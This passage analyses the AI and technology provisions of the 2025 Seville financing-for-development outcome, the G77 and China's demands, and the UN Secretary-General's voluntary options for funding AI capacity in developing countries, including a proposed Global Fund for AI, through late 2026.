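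The next sentence of 59(d) copies Article 7 of TRIPS almost word for word. Governments will protect and enforce intellectual property rights in a way that contributes to innovation and to "the transfer and dissemination of technology", with a balance of rights and obligations. Both sides had a reason to accept it, since it gave developed countries a promise to "protect and enforce" these rights and developing countries a statement of what the rights are for. *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026), a research paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, locates the agreement's development objectives in Articles 7 and 8 and argues that developed countries' focus on compliance risks sidelining them. It also argues that WTO members have never carried out the review that TRIPS requires. If so, repeating Article 7 in Seville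 was unlikely to change much by itself.

The last sentence of 59(d) is more practical. It lists measures by which governments support developing countries in using technologies, including licensing, capacity-building and "incentives or conditions linked to research and development, procurement or other funding". Under such a condition, a government that pays for a company's research could require it to license the results to manufacturers in poorer countries. The company could refuse by turning down the money, so this would satisfy the European Union's objection to coercion. It is also close to what the least developed countries wanted from Article 66.2 of TRIPS, but without the "clear targets" they had asked for.

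Preferential terms, which Iran had asked for, appear only in paragraph 59(e). There, governments "reiterate the need to accelerate the transfer of environmentally sound technologies" on favourable terms, including concessional and preferential ones, "as mutually agreed". Most of this wording was already agreed in target 17.7 of the Sustainable Development Goals. It could cover solar panels or water treatment but would not normally cover AI models or the chips that run them, so 59(e) does not change the terms on which developing countries get AI.

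The phrase "as mutually agreed" also limits what 59(e) does for green technology. Third World Resurgence, a magazine of the advocacy organisation Third World Network, criticised the same phrase in the 2025 pandemic agreement as "a clear exit route for technology holders", who can stall or reject a deal. The criticism applies here too, but a patent holder could refuse an offer it disliked even if governments had deleted the phrase. The greater weakness is the verb, because governments are only "reiterating the need" for faster transfer and none undertakes to offer companies anything in return for it.

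### The Group's demands and the adopted text

The table compares the main demands in the Group's initial inputs and its two statements with the whole Compromiso, because governments addressed some demands outside the technology chapter. "Met" means that governments adopted wording close to the request, even if that wording is weak.

| The Group's demand | What governments adopted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
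| Multilateral technology fund | No such fund | Absent |
| Adequate financing for AI capacity | 59(k): ensure its "mobilization", with no amount or payer | Partly met |
| Stronger voice in AI governance | 59(k): recognise the need for participation | Partly met |
| Digital skills of public officials | 27(k), 27(l), 27(o): capacity of tax, customs and local authorities; 59(a): training on STI policy | Partly met |
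| Open science | 59(l): more cooperation on open science, open data and open-source technology | Met |
| Rules against anti-competitive behaviour | 59(b): call for stronger competition rules in digital markets | Met |
| Technology that complements workers | Only a remark in 42 on automation and low-cost exports, and general support for jobs and skills | Absent |
| Action against brain drain | Nothing | Absent |
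| Entrepreneurship | 21 and 32(g): general support, none of it in the technology chapter | Partly met |
| Patent flexibilities | Nothing | Absent |
| FfD Forum to discuss AI and finance | 61(e): dialogues on AI and fintech | Met |

Governments left out the fund but kept some of the activities it was meant to pay for. In 59(f) they encourage "national and global innovation challenges", the only example the Group had given of the fund's work, and in 59(l) they resolve to cooperate more on international research. They also kept a provision, now 59(h), on access to "science, technology and innovation funds", but will facilitate this access "through capacity-building and knowledge-sharing". This is close to what the United Kingdom had wanted, and in practice could mean helping countries apply to existing funds.

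The adopted text is also weaker than the zero draft on the online university for the least developed countries. The zero draft urged governments to put the university into operation, but in paragraph 59(f) they only recall a commitment to study whether it is feasible.

Entrepreneurship is a borderline case. Despite the Group's complaint in February, the word is still missing from the technology chapter and still appears in just two provisions. The result for brain drain is worse than the table suggests. Governments promise more scholarships in 59(a) and more student exchanges with developed countries in 59(f). These are useful, but without measures to encourage graduates to return, they could add to the loss of trained people that worried the Group.

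Matching wording does not prove that the Group influenced the text. The evidence for its influence is strongest on competition. The Group's initial inputs called for an "open, non-discriminatory, fair and inclusive environment" for technological development, paragraph 59(b) uses nearly the same phrase, and the Group said in February that the zero draft had addressed its suggestions. The evidence is weaker on AI financing, because "adequate financing" was in the draft before the Group publicly endorsed it. On the FfD Forum, the Group's April remarks responded to a numbered item in the draft at the time, so the idea may already have been there. Several other delegations had also wanted fintech kept out of the Global Dialogue.

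### The study and the two-year review

In paragraph 59(q), governments ask the UN's inter-agency task team on STI to assess "the major obstacles" to the international spread of technologies that serve the Sustainable Development Goals, and to recommend ways to overcome them. They mention zero- and low-emission technologies but do not exclude others, so the team could look at AI.

The request is broad enough to reopen arguments that negotiators closed in 59(d), since patents, prices, sanctions and poor electricity supply could all count as obstacles. But governments set no deadline, did not say which meeting should receive the study, and did not promise to act on it. The task team is part of the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, so its work depends on the resources that governments promised in 59(n) without specifying an amount.

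The other follow-up is the review cycle in 65(b). The FfD Forum will discuss the overall financing framework every year and each action area in depth every second year. It will cover private finance, trade, the international financial system and data in 2026, and technology, tax, development cooperation and debt in 2027. Technology will therefore have two in-depth reviews before the Goals expire in 2030. The second falls in 2029, the year by which governments will consider whether they need another follow-up conference.

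The UN's Inter-Agency Task Force on Financing for Development will report on progress each year, and paragraph 65(e) invites countries to submit their own reports, which are voluntary. The Task Force can compare spending on tax assistance with the promised doubling, but for AI capacity it will first have to decide what counts as financing and how much would be adequate. Governments that disagree with its findings can point out that they never agreed to either definition.

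## Where money for AI capacity could come from after Seville

In paragraph 59(k) of the Compromiso, governments promised to mobilise "adequate financing" for AI capacity without giving an amount. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an initial 1 billion to 3 billion dollars for the countries with the least capacity. His United Nations report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, was dated 2 July 2025, the third day of the Seville conference. Negotiators had finished the Compromiso two weeks earlier, so they could not have used the published figure.

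Governments had requested the report in the Global Digital Compact. They stressed investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy" and asked for voluntary options, in a passage reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Guterres therefore had no mandate to propose a tax, but he concluded that public investment was "essential" because private money would not reach the countries that needed it most.

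### Five tiers and a minimum capacity

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity, according to their computing power, data, skilled workers, national strategy, international cooperation and digital economy. The suitable sources of money differ by tier.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no national AI strategy | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
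| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries, pilot projects in health or farming | Mostly the same as tier 0 |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or computing clusters, first start-ups | Development banks and public-private partnerships, alongside philanthropy |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use, stable power, access to advanced cloud services | Similar to tier 2, with more money for growing companies |
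| 4, "AI developers" | Companies and institutes that train large models | Private shareholders and lenders |

Private investors mostly avoid the two lowest tiers because the likely return is too small for the risk. A data centre in a country with frequent power cuts has high costs and few paying customers, so a lender might want more interest than the project could earn. Governments promised in 59(k) only to mobilise money, so they could keep that promise by mobilising it for tier 3 while countries in tier 0 received nothing.

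Guterres defined a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity for tier 0. A country with this capacity would have enough skills, computing power, data and models to test AI in its public services, along with a national strategy and cooperation with other countries. It would reuse models trained by others and could rent some of its computing power through the cloud. Its officials would know enough to write rules for AI and take part in international negotiations. Many governments would have to start with the strategy, since 84% of the least developed countries had none in 2024, compared with 59% of all UN member states.

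This definition partly answers Australia's question about what "adequate financing" meant. However, Guterres set no quantities in the report, such as an amount of computing power or a number of trained people, so it would be hard to tell when a country had reached the minimum.

Governments had already announced much larger sums for AI. In early 2025, the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create a 60 billion dollar fund, and the European Union launched 200 billion euros of investment. Guterres cautioned that several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. He added that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, recent announcements would "not necessarily" reach 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, 10 of them among the least developed. Those 48 are just over half of the 92 states the UN considers vulnerable, which are the least developed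 countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states.

The 48 states are at risk of missing out on funding, though some may yet find money elsewhere. That figure is based on the assumption that a fund the summit had only resolved to create would reach every African country. If it did not, more states would be at risk.

### The Global Fund for AI

In September 2024, a UN expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, recommended a Global Fund for AI to "put a floor under the AI divide". The group thought existing UN funds were unsuitable. The Joint SDG Fund, for example, has little AI expertise, struggles to raise money from companies and does not always pay governments directly.

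Guterres outlined the recommended fund in the United Nations report. Governments and foundations would supply most of the money voluntarily, and development banks and companies could add to it. With $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, and some of them towards tier 2, over two to four years. By then they should find it easier to get development finance. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

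A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would guide the fund's operations, and independent panels would assess investments. A separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. The fund would publish contributions and decisions, but report its spending only as a total. Guterres did not say how many seats or votes recipients would get.

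His main model for paying out the money was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries reach agreed targets. It has disbursed more than 65 billion dollars since 2002, an average of nearly 3 billion a year. The upper figure for the AI fund is about what the Global Fund spends in one year.

Payment by results could work badly in tier 0 countries, because a ministry with few trained staff may miss a target due to the same shortage that makes it need help. Guterres kept ordinary grants as an option, noting that they would give these countries more predictable support.

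The Group had requested a multilateral fund for technology in general. The Global Fund for AI would cover only AI and would start with the poorest countries, so Brazil, India and China could expect little from it. It would not ease patent terms for anyone either. For the Group's least developed members, it is still the more useful proposal because it specifies an amount, a purpose and a rough plan for running the fund.

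### What 1 billion to 3 billion dollars would mean

If the fund shared its money equally among all 92 vulnerable states, each would get about 11 million dollars from a fund of 1 billion, or about 33 million from a fund of 3 billion. Over four years, the smaller amount comes to less than 3 million a year. That could pay for training, rented computing power and a small national centre, but probably not for a large data centre and its electricity.

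Guterres expected the minimum capacity to be "of similar scale" from one country to another, though he did not propose equal shares. This assumption makes budgeting easier but is harder to defend for very small and very large populations. A payment of 33 million dollars is roughly 3,000 dollars per person in Tuvalu and 25 cents per person in Ethiopia. The fund could also begin with fewer countries. With 30, the average payment would rise to between 33 million and 100 million dollars, and the other 62 countries would have to wait.

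Among other new sources, Guterres suggested a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of perhaps 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion to $30 trillion.

Whether this is realistic depends on what counts as a transaction, which Guterres did not define. If only a company's own sales count, a company with 300 billion dollars in annual revenue would give 30 million to 150 million dollars a year. Even at the higher rate, about seven such companies would be needed to raise 1 billion dollars in a year. Counting every payment that passes through a platform would make the target much easier to reach, but companies might be less willing to join.

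Guterres cited the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency, as a success. The charge has raised more than 2.5 billion dollars since 2006, or around 130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would need almost eight years to collect its first billion, about twice the longest period he gave for using the money. Even this estimate may be optimistic, since governments impose the airline charge on passengers, whereas a platform could stop donating at any time.

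He also suggested small contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges and other blockchain services. These would be voluntary too, and he did not estimate how much they might raise.

### Bonds, debt swaps and help in kind

AI development bonds would make money pledged for later years available sooner. Guterres took the idea from vaccine bonds, which donor governments back with legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells the bonds, passes the proceeds to the vaccine alliance Gavi immediately, and repays investors as the donors pay. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

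Donors still pay the full bill, plus interest, so bonds help only if governments are willing to make long-term pledges. They also suit computing equipment less well than vaccines, because a child's immunity can last for decades, while processors might be obsolete long before donors finish paying for them. Bonds would make more sense for buildings, power connections or long training programmes.

In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of a country's debt, and the country spends an equivalent amount on AI. The creditor could set conditions, such as training a certain number of specialists. A swap frees money only if the country would otherwise have repaid the debt. If it was heading for default anyway, it would have to find new money for AI or cut other spending. Spain and the World Bank launched a hub for debt swaps at Seville, according to the United Nations, and this hub might support swaps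 for AI.

Grants could also reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies, and development institutions could buy local banks' loans for AI projects so that the banks could lend again. Guterres acknowledged that these methods would probably work only after a country had reached the minimum capacity, so they do not solve the problem in tier 0.

Two other proposals would not raise money. One was a platform where funders could share plans, avoid duplication and agree on how to measure results. The other was a system for matching countries with donated or cheap help, including training, data and credits for computing time. Companies would provide their services without profit and in return would reach new customers and skilled workers in developing countries.

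In-kind help, such as free computing credits from companies, could reach tier 0 countries much faster than a new fund, and a ministry with no computing power has good reason to accept it. But a company may offer credits partly to gain long-term customers, and Guterres warned in the United Nations report that countries could become mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere. In-kind help would be safer if recipients could later move their data and systems to another provider.

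### From the report to December 2026

The UN's online tracker marks the Compact's request for financing options as "completed". The request's only milestone was for Guterres to submit the report, which he did. Neither the Compact nor the milestone required the General Assembly to approve any of the options, or governments to pay for them.

The Group brought technology back to the General Assembly on 14 October 2025, when Iraq tabled a draft resolution on its behalf, *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025). On 26 November, the economic committee that received the draft voted on a related resolution on information and communications technologies. It passed by 174 votes to 2, with Israel abstaining, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). Argentina and the United States voted against it.

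Donors were less willing to support the Group's own text on trade. The committee adopted it by 124 votes to 2, with 47 countries abstaining, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union. A voluntary fund would need money from these governments.

By January 2026 the Group was using Guterres's report as a basis for further requests. In a statement during talks on the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, it welcomed the report and said that discussions of AI rules must come with "adequate financing", capacity-building and technology transfer.

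The following month, Guterres went to an AI summit in New Delhi to ask for money. "Our target is $3 billion," he said in remarks published by UN India, adding that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. The target was the top of his own range. According to AFP's *AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few billionaires'* (2026), he appealed directly to technology tycoons, which was sensible because companies can give without waiting for a government to support the UN's plans.

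The first part of the 2025 report to be put into practice was help in kind. Guterres had invited governments to create centres for AI cooperation and offer them to a UN-supported network. The Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai is a founding member, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). At the launch, the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian called for concrete cooperation on training and on applying AI. China had not asked for more AI funding in the Seville talks either, and a network lets each government decide what to offer and keep control of its own centre.

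The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva over the next two days. Johnson reports in *From AI to 'killer robots'* that Guterres there described public support for AI capacity in developing countries as "a rounding error" compared with private investment in AI infrastructure. Uruguay, speaking for the Group, listed four priorities, the second of which was to put the voluntary financing options into practice. The G77 and China wanted the money to cover infrastructure as well as people and institutions, which is broader than the minimum capacity for tier 0.

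The Group did not name the Global Fund for AI in its January or July statement, and it did not mention its own multilateral technology fund again. It had accepted that contributions would be voluntary. Endorsing "options" may have been easier than endorsing the Global Fund, from which the coalition's richer members would gain little.

On 17 July, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for the network. He also said that he would "soon" present recommendations for the Global Fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). A year after his report, the fund was still at the stage of recommendations. The Group's foreign ministers met on 25 September and said in the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) that the inequitable technological system that had helped bring the Group together persisted.

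Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). His successor will probably do most of the work of raising 3 billion dollars.

### Falling aid and a mandate for the banks

In the Compromiso, governments committed no specific sum of public money to AI capacity. Donors could add money later, but the trend in aid makes this hard to count on. Official aid fell by 23.1% from 2024 to 2025, mainly because of cuts by the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan, according to OECD data in UN News' *Countries vow faster action on development financing in annual declaration* (2026).

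Many donors had planned their 2025 budgets before the Seville conference, so the fall in aid does not show that they broke a promise made there. But it does affect what a voluntary fund can expect to receive. A government that contributes to the Global Fund from a shrinking aid budget may take the money from health or food programmes, and poor countries would then gain AI capacity but lose other aid.

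The amount is not the main obstacle. If every major donor had met the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in 2023, aid would have been 200 billion dollars higher. The full 3 billion dollars for AI is 1.5% of that shortfall. In their yearly declaration on the Sustainable Development Goals in July 2026, governments again urged developed countries to meet the target.

The better argument for Seville is that governments gave development banks and voluntary funders a mandate. In his September 2025 report on the conference, Guterres described an aim of tripling multilateral development banks' lending. He also counted 130 initiatives that coalitions of governments, institutions and others had launched alongside the Compromiso. The goal of one is to double, by 2030, the number of national development banks that attract private capital. Development banks can lend for AI without a new UN fund,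 and some already finance AI projects.

Support for tax collection shows how such a mandate can lead to funding. According to the United Nations, major donors backed the target of doubling this support by 2030 with their own pledge in an Addis Tax Initiative declaration. Donors could adopt the figure of $1 billion to $3 billion in Guterres's report for AI capacity, but governments did not agree to it in the Compromiso.

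Tripling the banks' lending would also help some countries more than others. Those in tiers 2 and 3 can borrow for data centres and repay from the growth of their digital economies. A tier 0 country mostly needs grants or very cheap loans. The World Bank offers both through its arm for the poorest countries, which relies partly on contributions from donor governments. Those contributions may fall when aid budgets shrink, so the banks cannot fully protect the poorest countries from the cuts.
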